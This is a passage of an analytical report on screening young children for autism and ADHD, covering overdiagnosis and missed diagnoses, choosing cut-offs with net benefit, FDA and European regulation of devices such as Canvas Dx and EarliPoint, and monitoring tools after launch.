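The evidence for that warning is indirect. The review estimates that 3.8% of children aged 5 to 15 have ADHD and 1.2% of young people are autistic. It also estimates that these shares have been broadly stable for decades while demand on services has risen sharply. Patient Safety Learning's *ADHD and autism at risk of over-diagnosis, says government review* (2026) reports that diagnoses now appear to exceed the expected number in some younger age groups.

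Strictly, diagnoses beyond the true number of cases are wrong diagnoses, not overdiagnoses. The expected number of cases could also be too low. In the US, 3.2% of eight-year-olds are counted as autistic, well over twice the review's estimate, and much of that gap must come from differences in how people define and look for autism.

There is little evidence on whether an ADHD label helps children with milder symptoms. Luise Kazda and colleagues reviewed 334 studies in 2021 and found only five that examined the benefits and harms of diagnosing and treating milder cases. In 2022 Kazda's team matched Australian adolescents who had an ADHD diagnosis with others who had similar symptoms and no diagnosis. The diagnosed group did not report a better quality of life, and its odds of self-harm were about 2.5 times as high. The diagnosis may not have caused the self-harm, because matching on symptoms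 cannot remove every difference between the groups, and families often seek a diagnosis when a child is struggling.

Medication has clearer benefits and harms. The Multimodal Treatment Study of ADHD, an American trial, randomly assigned 579 children aged seven to nine to different treatments. After 14 months, carefully managed medication had reduced the main symptoms more than behavioural therapy had. By three years, children who had started stimulants during the study were about 2 centimetres shorter than children who had never taken them, although by then families were choosing their own treatment. Le Zhang and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2025 that, among people in Sweden diagnosed with ADHD, the rate of first suicidal behaviour was about 17% lower in those who started medication than in those who did not. Medication may help a child with severe ADHD a great deal, but a child who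 would have managed well without treatment is exposed to the side effects for little benefit.

For autism, the burden comes mostly from time-consuming therapy. *Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* notes that the studies in one Cochrane review of intensive behavioural treatment reported no adverse effects, but this is weak reassurance if the researchers did not look for any.

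None of the studies described here measured how much autism overdiagnosis a screening programme would cause. Researchers could estimate it by following children to about age 12 at clinics that screen and clinics that do not. If the screening clinics still had more diagnosed children at that age, and the extra children were no happier or better supported than similar undiagnosed children at the other clinics, many of the extra diagnoses would be overdiagnoses.

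### Missed children

Two adults whose autism was missed in childhood raised the consequences of late diagnosis in the UK National Screening Committee's consultation. One, diagnosed at 21, described childhood anger and violence that led to long-term counselling for anger and self-harm. The other, a woman diagnosed at 37, pointed to the high death rate among autistic people and the number of young people sectioned before anyone recognised their autism. Both accepted that screening before age five could not yet be supported, but they wanted it for older children, and the woman suggested six or seven.

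The committee replied that later screening would probably be more accurate but would have less effect on a child's life. The Swadlincote Asperger's Society listed further harms, including bullying, unemployment and sexual abuse. Most of its figures describe autistic people in general, many of whom were diagnosed early. The figures are good evidence that autistic people need more help, but they do not measure how much harm earlier diagnosis would prevent.

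Mariko Hosozawa and colleagues came closer to that question in 2021, with a study that has followed British children born around 2000. Autistic children diagnosed after starting school had more depressive symptoms at 14, and more often harmed themselves, than those diagnosed before school. Late diagnosis may be part of the cause. But depression can also lead a teenager to a clinic, where someone first recognises their autism, and children diagnosed late differ from the others in ways that affect their mental health. Delaying diagnoses at random would be unethical, but a trial of screening would come close to that experiment by making some diagnoses earlier.

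A child whom a tool misses can also end up worse off than if they had not been screened. Autistica told the committee that people whom a screening tool fails to identify might be put off seeking a diagnosis later. *Attention to Eyes Is Present but in Decline*, a commentary on eye tracking in babies, raises the same concern about parents, who may take a negative result to mean that their child will not develop autism. A trial could measure false reassurance by comparing the age at diagnosis of autistic children the tool misses with that of similar children in clinics that do not screen.

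### What a cut-off assumes

Any cut-off trades some of these harms against others. Perochon and colleagues set SenseToKnow's cut-off with the Youden index, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. At 2% prevalence there are 49 toddlers who are not autistic for each one who is, so equal weighting implies that missing one autistic child is as bad as 49 unneeded assessments, whether or not researchers state that view.

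The number of false positives implicitly treated as equal to one missed child changes with prevalence, even if views about the relative harms stay the same. It is 19 for ADHD at 5% prevalence and just over 2 in a clinic where 30% of the children are autistic. It was about 7 in the Duke comparison that produced the cut-off, which included 328 neurotypical toddlers and 49 autistic ones.

The index rises as the cut-off is lowered, as long as each step gains more sensitivity than it loses in specificity, and it peaks where the gain and the loss are equal. At that peak, toddlers who score right at the cut-off are as likely to be autistic as toddlers in general, though this holds only approximately because real data are uneven. A service using this cut-off to screen a whole population would therefore offer a full assessment to some children whose scores gave no particular reason to suspect autism.

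Some parents might gladly accept 49 unneeded assessments to find one more autistic child. That view is defensible, but it should be argued for rather than assumed.

### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way of making the judgement explicit in 2006. Their measure, net benefit, counts true positives and subtracts false positives, giving each false positive a weight that reflects how bad it is compared with a missed case. Suppose that a service considers one missed autistic child as bad as k unneeded assessments. For a group of 10,000 toddlers:

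Net benefit = autistic children flagged − (other children flagged ÷ k)

Dividing the result by 10,000 gives the form usually found in journals. Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a tool is worth using on this measure only if its net benefit is positive and higher than that of the alternatives. The weight also implies referring any child whose chance of being autistic is above 1 in k + 1, which is about 5% when k is 20.

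At 2% prevalence, SenseToKnow flags 176 autistic toddlers and 1,882 others, or about 10.7 others for each autistic child. Referring children on the app's result therefore has a positive net benefit, compared with referring nobody, only if missing an autistic child is more than about 10.7 times as bad as an unneeded assessment (k > 10.7). With the M-CHAT-R/F score added, the app flags 184 autistic toddlers and 774 others, and the break-even k falls to about 4.2.

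The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 toddlers for four values of k. It includes M-CHAT-R/F with the accuracy found in its main validation, the earlier M-CHAT/F with the accuracy found in a primary care network, and a full assessment for every toddler.

| Approach | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SenseToKnow | −201 | −13 | 82 | 138 |
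| SenseToKnow with M-CHAT-R/F | 29 | 106 | 145 | 168 |
| M-CHAT-R/F, main validation | 150 | 160 | 165 | 168 |
| M-CHAT/F, primary care network | −22 | 28 | 53 | 68 |
| Assess every toddler | −1,760 | −780 | −290 | 4 |

If k is 20, the app's net benefit of 82 means it does as much good as finding 82 autistic children with no false positives. A service that accepts this value of k should also change the cut-off, because the published one was chosen using the Youden index and a higher one might give a higher net benefit.

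The questionnaire is a harder alternative to beat than referring nobody. At its validation accuracy, the questionnaire does better than the app alone at every weight in the table, and adding the app to it helps only when k is above about 50. When the questionnaire's accuracy in routine care is used instead, the app does better once k passes 14. That comparison favors the app, because nobody has measured the app's accuracy under the same routine conditions.

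The break-even figure of 10.7 also depends on several assumptions, and changing them moves it a long way.

| Change in assumption | Break-even value of k for SenseToKnow |
|---|---|
| 3.2% of children are autistic, the US count | 6.6 |
| Assessing a child with another delay is not a wasted assessment | About 8 |
| 1.2% are autistic, the Independent Review's estimate | 18 |
| Half of the autistic children flagged would have been referred anyway | 21 |
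| The accuracy measured in Black toddlers | 25 |

The fourth row matters most for population screening. The formula counts every autistic child the app flags as a benefit of the app, but in the Israeli milestone study, parents or nurses had already raised a concern about roughly half of the autistic children by age two. The figure of 21 is an upper estimate, since some of the non-autistic children would also have been referred without the app. The last row is based on very few children.

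For ADHD, the Alberta kindergarten model would flag about six children who do not go on to a diagnosis for each one who does. That ratio is lower than SenseToKnow's, but a false positive should not carry the same weight for both tools. A false positive does little harm if a flag leads only to another look by the teacher next term, but it can do much more if flags often lead to a prescription.

Net benefit, as defined here, leaves out wrong diagnoses and overdiagnosis. A rough correction is possible for diagnoses that do not last. If 16% of the autistic toddlers found by the app later lost the diagnosis, and the service counted them all as errors, the break-even point would rise from 10.7 to about 13. Counting them all as errors is probably too harsh, because most children who lose an early diagnosis still have developmental difficulties. Nobody has the data to correct similarly for overdiagnosis.

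### Why people choose different weights

People who worry about overdiagnosis would choose a low k. The Independent Review warns that healthy experiences can be treated as medical problems, and that an inaccurate diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment or hide other causes of a child's difficulties. Some critics wanted the review to go further. In *The Fonagy Report*, the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff (2026) calls it a missed opportunity to challenge the idea that autism and ADHD are neurodevelopmental conditions. The concern about labels is strongest for ADHD in young children, because a diagnosis can lead to medication and a child's birth date noticeably affects the chance of being diagnosed. It is weaker for a two-year-old with marked signs of autism.

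People who stress missed girls and late-diagnosed adults would choose a high k. IBTimes UK's *ADHD and Autism 'Overdiagnosis' Review Raises Questions Over Timing* (2026) notes that the warning about overdiagnosis came just as more women are gaining recognition. The National Autistic Society objected that the review's interim report focused too much on people's motives for seeking a diagnosis, according to Sky News' *Youngsters 'incentivised' to get ADHD and autism diagnoses* (2026). NSUN's *Putting ‘overdiagnosis’ to bed* (2026), from a network led by people with experience of mental distress, says the review found no widespread overdiagnosis of mental ill-health. That claim is too strong for ADHD and autism, where the review found too little evidence to conclude that overdiagnosis is common but did not rule it out.

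People who worry about unneeded diagnoses and people who worry about missed children may both be right, but about different children. A school could be sending too many young-for-their-year boys for ADHD assessments while overlooking quiet, inattentive girls. A single cut-off cannot fix both problems, because raising it refers fewer of the boys but misses more of the girls. A better test and better teacher training would help with both.

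Some autistic people object to treating autism as a disease to detect. The woman diagnosed at 37 told the committee that too many people see autism as a difficulty, and she called it a gift. She was also among the firmest supporters of early identification, so people can hold this view and still support screening. But the view changes what counts as a benefit. In the Australian trial of coaching for parents, one of the main successes was that fewer children met the criteria for autism at age three. Someone who sees autism as a difference might not count that as a success, and would want to know whether those children could communicate better and were happier.

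Autistica proposed instead a general neurodiversity screen that would look for a range of conditions and difficulties. The committee replied that this might raise the share of positive results that were correct, but that nobody knew how accurate or acceptable such a screen would be. It invited a formal proposal.

Clinicians in overloaded services have a practical reason to choose a low k. England had about 100,000 open autism referrals in March 2022, according to the Swadlincote society's response, and more than 254,000 in December 2025, according to Hits Radio. Another 560,000 people had an open ADHD referral. The neuroscientist Uta Frith told the Science Media Centre that the interim report gave little hope of knowing what to do about the pressure on services.

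If a service cannot hire more staff, each unneeded assessment delays a child who is already waiting. SenseToKnow leads to 10.7 unneeded assessments for each autistic toddler it finds. If 30% of the waiting children are autistic, the same share as in the main Canvas Dx trial, those assessments would delay about three autistic children whose families had already asked for help. Under those conditions, even someone who cares only about autistic children should hesitate to use the app on everyone.

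The Independent Review proposes moving from a "diagnosis-dependent" system to a "needs-led plus diagnosis" one, in which children get support before, during and after assessment. RCPsych (2026), the psychiatrists' professional body, also wants earlier support, with access to specialist assessment for people who need it. Earlier support would reduce the harm of a missed diagnosis and the pressure to seek a label whose only benefit to a child is access to help. A screening tool would then be less useful, and the right k would probably be lower.

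### Who should set the weights

Developers should not choose the weight k, whether openly or through the Youden index. They cannot know how long local queues are, and a company that sells tests may gain from a more sensitive cut-off. In Britain, the UK National Screening Committee is the obvious body to set k, because it already judges benefits against harms for whole populations. Its 2022 consultation is a start, but it drew only ten responses, four from members of the public, and did not require respondents to say how many false alarms they would accept.

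The committee could put that question to a panel of people affected by screening errors. The panel should include autistic adults diagnosed early and late, parents whose children were wrongly flagged, parents still on a waiting list, teachers, and the clinicians who do the assessments. Members would hear the evidence and then answer a specific question, such as how many unneeded assessments of toddlers they would accept to find one more autistic toddler. The question must include the current wait and the support that follows a diagnosis, because both should affect the answer.

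Members will disagree, and the committee should publish the range of answers instead of an average. Suppose most answers fell between 5 and 30. At its published accuracy and 2% prevalence, SenseToKnow combined with M-CHAT-R/F would have a positive net benefit across that range, meaning it would be better than referring nobody. The app alone would be worse than referring nobody at the lower end and better at the upper end, so the committee would have to say publicly which members' view it was following and why. Developers would pick a cut-off to suit the chosen weight and test it on new children.

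One weakness of this method is that people give different answers when the same question mentions "children missed" instead of "children found", so the panel should see it worded both ways. The cut-off for publicly funded assessments has to be a public decision, rather than depend on each family's own weighting, because a family's choice to take an assessment lengthens the wait for other families, who have no say in it. Parents could still receive their child's estimated chance of autism and decide for themselves whether it worries them, and a parent who disagrees with the cut-off should always be able to ask a health visitor for a check.

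Autism and ADHD need separate panels, because an autism flag at two and an ADHD flag at five lead to different assessments and treatments. The committee should also ask the panels again whenever waiting times change substantially, because a weight that makes sense when a child can be seen in six weeks could do harm when the wait is a year.

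## Device authorisation and monitoring after launch

Even if a panel settled how many false alarms to accept, a developer would still need permission to sell the tool, and someone would have to check that it kept working. A medical device regulator decides whether a product is safe and accurate enough for its maker's stated use. A screening committee decides whether a whole programme does more good than harm, including the assessments, waits and support that follow a flag. Regulators do not usually ask whether clinics have room for extra referrals or whether children's lives improve, so a tool can satisfy a regulator and still fail most of the UK screening criteria.

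The two decisions also call for very different levels of accuracy. BlinkLab, an Australian company, enrolled the first child in the main trial of its smartphone autism test in March 2026, according to Jane Morgan Management's *Perth MedTech BlinkLab (ASX:BB1) Commences Pivotal FDA Study* (2026). An investor news report, Small Caps' *BlinkLab Completes Pivotal FDA Study Site Network*, reports that the FDA's threshold is 65% for both sensitivity and specificity. A test that just met this threshold would have a PPV of 44% in a clinic where 30% of the children were autistic. Among 10,000 toddlers at 2% prevalence, it would flag 3,560, of whom 130 (under 4%) would be autistic. BlinkLab's pilot found a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 84.7%, but even those would give a PPV of only about 10% in the general population.

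### The two authorised autism devices

US law puts any new kind of device in class III, the strictest class, until the FDA decides otherwise. The De Novo route lets a company ask for a lower class. Cognoa used it for Canvas Dx, and in June 2021 the FDA created a class II category, the pediatric autism spectrum disorder diagnosis aid (Federal Register, 2022). Companies with later products of the same type can use the simpler 510(k) route by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. EarliTec Diagnostics took that route with EarliPoint. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* lists six decisions in this category, all for these two companies.

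| Decision | Device | Children covered | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Canvas Dx | 18–72 months, with an existing concern | First device of its type |
| June 2022 | EarliPoint | 16–30 months, in specialised developmental disabilities centres | First clearance |
| 2023 | EarliPoint | As in 2022 | Second clearance |
| March 2025 | EarliPoint | 16–30 months, with an existing concern | No longer limited to specialised centres |
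| April 2025 | Canvas Dx | As in 2021 | Advance approval for some software updates |
| March 2026 | EarliPoint | 16–95 months, with an existing concern | Wider age range and a "borderline" result |

Arslan and Gül date EarliPoint's clearance to 2023, but the original clearance came on 8 June 2022, according to a record reproduced by Innolitics, a medical device consultancy.

The stated use of Canvas Dx is to help healthcare providers diagnose autism in children at risk of developmental delay "based on concerns of a parent, caregiver, or healthcare provider". EarliPoint's current stated use also requires a concern and limits the device to "qualified clinicians". Both devices need a prescription.

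According to the FDA's 2021 decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, Cognoa's labelling must warn that Canvas Dx is for professionals trained to interpret a behavioural assessment and diagnose autism, who should combine the result with the child's history and their own observations. The device may be unreliable for children whom the main trial excluded, such as those who are deaf or blind or have epilepsy or fragile X syndrome. A programme for all toddlers would have to include these children, and autism is more common than usual in those with epilepsy or fragile X.

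Every device in the category must also meet a set of FDA conditions called "special controls". The maker must measure sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV against a reference diagnosis under the expected conditions of use. It must also give the FDA a detailed technical description of the algorithm, an analysis of software hazards and a cybersecurity assessment, and show that the intended users can operate the device correctly. The label must summarise the clinical tests, explain how the maker chose the cut-offs, and state that the device cannot make a diagnosis by itself. The controls do not require accuracy figures by sex, race or language, or any measurement of accuracy after launch.

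The category covers autism only, so a model for ADHD would need a different legal basis. In 2013 the FDA authorised NEBA, a brain-wave test for ADHD in people aged 6 to 17, but it too is an aid to a clinical evaluation.

### Children with no raised concern

Using either device on every toddler would fall outside its stated use. American doctors may use a cleared device in ways its label does not cover, but the maker may not promote that use and would need a new FDA decision to add it to the label.

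When the FDA authorised Canvas Dx in 2021, it reasoned that a child wrongly treated for autism might still benefit from the therapy, because someone had already raised a concern about the child's development. Although this is reasonable for a child who is late to talk, it doesn't apply to a toddler with no difficulties, whose family could spend months in appointments and therapy the child doesn't need.

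If a service offered Canvas Dx to 10,000 toddlers, 200 of them autistic, and the autistic and non-autistic groups each got the same mix of results as in the device's main trial, about 7,600 toddlers would get no result. About 103 autistic children and 485 others would get a positive result, so the PPV would also change, to about 18%, compared with 81% in the trial.

The FDA also compared the average age at diagnosis in the trial, 2.8 years, with the national average of 4.3. This is weak evidence that the device leads to earlier diagnosis, because the trial excluded children aged six or over, which lowers the average, and specialists made the diagnoses without seeing the device's result.

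### How EarliPoint's stated use has widened

In March 2025, the FDA allowed EarliPoint to be used outside specialised centres. EarliTec, its manufacturer, called the new wording a clarification and submitted no new trial. The change matters more than that suggests, because a positive result is less reliable where fewer of the children tested are autistic. In the existing trial, 47% of the 475 children were autistic, as were 76% of those who tested positive. If 20% of the children tested in an ordinary clinic were autistic, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only 48% of those who tested positive were autistic.

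The March 2026 clearance came with a new trial of children aged 31 to 95 months. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026) reproduces the FDA's summary, which gives a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3% for both trials together. Those figures cover 676 of the 1,064 children, leaving out 252 whose clinicians were unsure of their diagnosis and 136 with a borderline result. If borderline results count as negative, sensitivity falls to 69.0% overall and 63.5% in the older children. Leaving out children with uncertain diagnoses is a form of spectrum bias, since clinicians most need help with these children.

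The summary also appears to contain an error. It gives the same negative likelihood ratio, 0.18, for younger and older children, but the counts for the older group give about 0.33. A negative result in a four-year-old therefore lowers the odds of autism to about a third of what they were, not to less than a fifth.

### Alerts in medical records

A health-record model might avoid FDA review altogether, because the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet all four of the law's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains how the agency applies them. SenseToKnow and EarliPoint fail the first criterion because they analyse images or signals.

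| Criterion | A model that reads medical records |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Usually passes, since vital signs from separate visits do not normally count as a pattern |
| Uses medical information about the patient | Passes if accepted sources support each input's relevance to care |
| Gives a clinician recommendations, not a specific diagnosis or instruction | Unclear for a risk score |
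| Lets the clinician check the basis of the recommendation | Depends on the design |

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. The agency deleted that statement in January 2026, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports. It now lists several risk scores among products over which it would use enforcement discretion, meaning that the software may legally be a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* describes the relaxation of this criterion as the biggest change from the 2022 version.

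One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. An autism score at 30 days of age looks similar, but the relevance of its inputs is less well established. Doctors accept that smoking causes heart disease but have no comparable agreement about how a newborn's billing codes relate to autism. The FDA continues to regulate software whose inputs lack established relevance.

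The fourth criterion may be even harder for a complex model to meet. The FDA describes a breast-screening program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that remains a device because clinicians cannot see which inputs it uses, how well the training data match their patients, or what drove a recommendation. Duke would have to supply all of this information for its ADHD model, which draws on a child's whole medical history. The Israeli team could do so more easily for its compact autism model, which has far fewer inputs. The clinicians Emovon and colleagues interviewed wanted much the same information.

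If a record model meets these conditions, the United States will regulate software that scores every baby less strictly than a device for children already in a clinic. A hospital that installs such an alert should therefore commission its own prospective test rather than treat a lack of FDA objections as evidence that the model works.

### Apps and chatbots for parents

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA does not enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Its guidance on general wellness products could cover a diary of a toddler's first words. Makers of such products should avoid features that imply a diagnosis or a threshold, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. An app that tells a parent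 that a child's score is in the autism range would therefore probably need clearance.

General chatbots are harder to classify as medical devices because the legal definition depends on what the maker intends, and most makers say their chatbots are not for diagnosis. A parent who describes a child's behaviour may still get a reply that mentions autism or ADHD. Nobody can calculate the positive predictive value of that reply, because replies change with the parent's wording and with each new version of the chatbot. The safest use is to help the parent prepare for an appointment, for example by listing what the doctor will want to know.

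### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing or predicting disease. Software that informs diagnostic decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must review it before the maker can apply the CE mark. The regulation also requires makers to keep collecting and reviewing evidence on performance after launch. The FDA's special controls for autism devices do not include this requirement.

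The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must review the device, as it would for most autism or ADHD models. The Act will add duties for developers, who will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, train on suitably representative data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and monitor the system after launch. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses. Until the Act's duties apply to medical devices, most requirements will come from the device regulation.

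Arslan and Gül searched the peer-reviewed literature and found no CE-marked autism screening device that uses AI. They contrasted this with the two American authorisations, but the contrast is weak because neither American device is for screening. Their search could also have missed a European product whose maker obtained the mark without publishing a study.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices. The rules come from older EU law, which let makers certify many software products themselves. Since June 2025, makers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor products on the market and report serious incidents. The MHRA does not decide whether to screen a population, so a company with a valid device would still have to persuade the UK National Screening Committee to recommend screening.

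### What to watch once a tool is live

General FDA rules require makers to report harmful events, but these reports would reveal little about a screening tool's accuracy, because a missed case does not look like a harmful event at the time. In the main Canvas Dx trial, the investigators reported no adverse events, although the device misclassified 16 children. The service using the tool therefore has to look for errors itself.

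Suppose a service screens 1,000 toddlers a month with SenseToKnow and M-CHAT-R/F together, and has decided that missing one autistic child is as bad as doing ten unneeded assessments. If the tools perform at their published accuracy and 2% of the toddlers are autistic, the service can expect to flag about 96 toddlers a month, of whom about 18 are autistic. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real service should set its own before launch.

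| Measure | Investigate | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers flagged each month | Fewer than 68 or more than 124 | Outside that range two months running, with no explanation |
| Autistic children among each 200 flagged children assessed (about 38 expected) | 28 or fewer | 18 or fewer |
| Flag rate in any group of at least 500 children | 1.3 times the rate in other children | 1.5 times the rate in other children |
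| Share of autistic children diagnosed by age four whom the tool had flagged | Below 75% | Below 60% |

The monthly range allows three standard deviations of chance variation on each side, so a tool working normally would rarely fall outside it. The flag rate gives the quickest warning because it can be calculated without waiting for diagnoses. It could jump if a tablet update altered the camera image, or drop if staff began skipping the questionnaire.

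The second rule follows from the chosen weight. With 18 autistic children among 200, there are just over ten unneeded assessments for each child found, so by the service's own weighting the tool does slightly more harm than good. A tool still working at its published accuracy would almost never score that low by chance, while one whose PPV had fallen to 6% would do so more than nine times in ten. PPV can also be low because autism is less common among the children screened. If the service expanded to an area where 1.2% of toddlers were autistic, the PPV would drop from 19% to about 12% with no change in the tool, and the service would have to decide whether screening there was still worthwhile.

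Waiting lists make this rule slow to detect problems. If a diagnosis takes a year, the service will screen another 12,000 toddlers before it learns that something went wrong. The service could reserve early appointments for 50 randomly chosen flagged children a month and have its first 200 results within about six months.

The group rule would catch gaps like the one Perochon and colleagues found between Black and White toddlers when the app was used alone. The service should then pause the tool for everyone, because switching it off for one group would deny those children a tool that is still offered to others.

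To find missed children, the service has to search the records of everyone it screened, at age four and again at about eight. The result at four will make the tool look better than it is, since flagged children tend to be diagnosed sooner. A tool that falls below 60% even at four has clearly failed, but one that passes still needs the check at eight.

An ADHD flag at age five may lead only to the teacher observing the child again. The service would have to wait about four years to count diagnoses, but after one term it could count how many flagged pupils still had difficulties in two settings.

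When a service stops using a tool because of a fault, it should still assess the children already flagged and offer another check to those screened since the fault began. The developer should not decide whether to stop the tool, because it loses money when the tool stops.

### Updates and new hardware

Updates can change how a tool behaves after launch. Sollis and colleagues note that Cognoa adjusted Canvas Dx's thresholds in 2023 so that more children got a definite result. In April 2025 the FDA approved a predetermined change control plan for Canvas Dx, which lists the changes the manufacturer may make without a new clearance. Cognoa may move the decision thresholds, retrain the model on new data and add questions to the questionnaires. It has to test each change, and the intended use must stay the same. Cognoa submitted no new clinical trial for this approval, and the published summary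 gives no limit on how far the thresholds may move.

The plan is a sensible way to regulate a diagnostic aid, because a model that is never updated would slowly become outdated. A screening service needs tighter control because losing one percentage point of specificity would wrongly flag about 98 more toddlers in every 10,000. The service should run each new version silently alongside the old one on the same recordings and count the children whose result changes. If total flags would rise by more than a tenth, the body that set the original cut-off should decide whether to adopt the new version, since the extra children would join the same waiting list.

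New tablets need a similar check. Staff should record the tablet model and software version with every score, and compare flag rates across models and versions. Before changing models, they could test a few hundred toddlers on both the old and new tablets, in random order, and see whether a child's results differ more between the two tablets than between two sessions on the old one.

### What companies publish

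Cognoa has come closest to publishing such monitoring data, with the results from its first 254 prescriptions. These results cover a single period and only children already under a clinician's care, and they do not show how many children the device missed were later diagnosed. EarliPoint's published accuracy figures come from trials. Neither company appears to regularly publish figures by group, by software version or for missed children.

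Cognoa's update plan relies on data from real use, so the company must already collect some of the data a monitoring report would need. England publishes regular performance figures for its national screening programmes, including newborn hearing tests. A health service buying an autism or ADHD tool could use its contract to require the supplier to publish regular figures for each software version, and could reserve the right to stop paying if the supplier doesn't.
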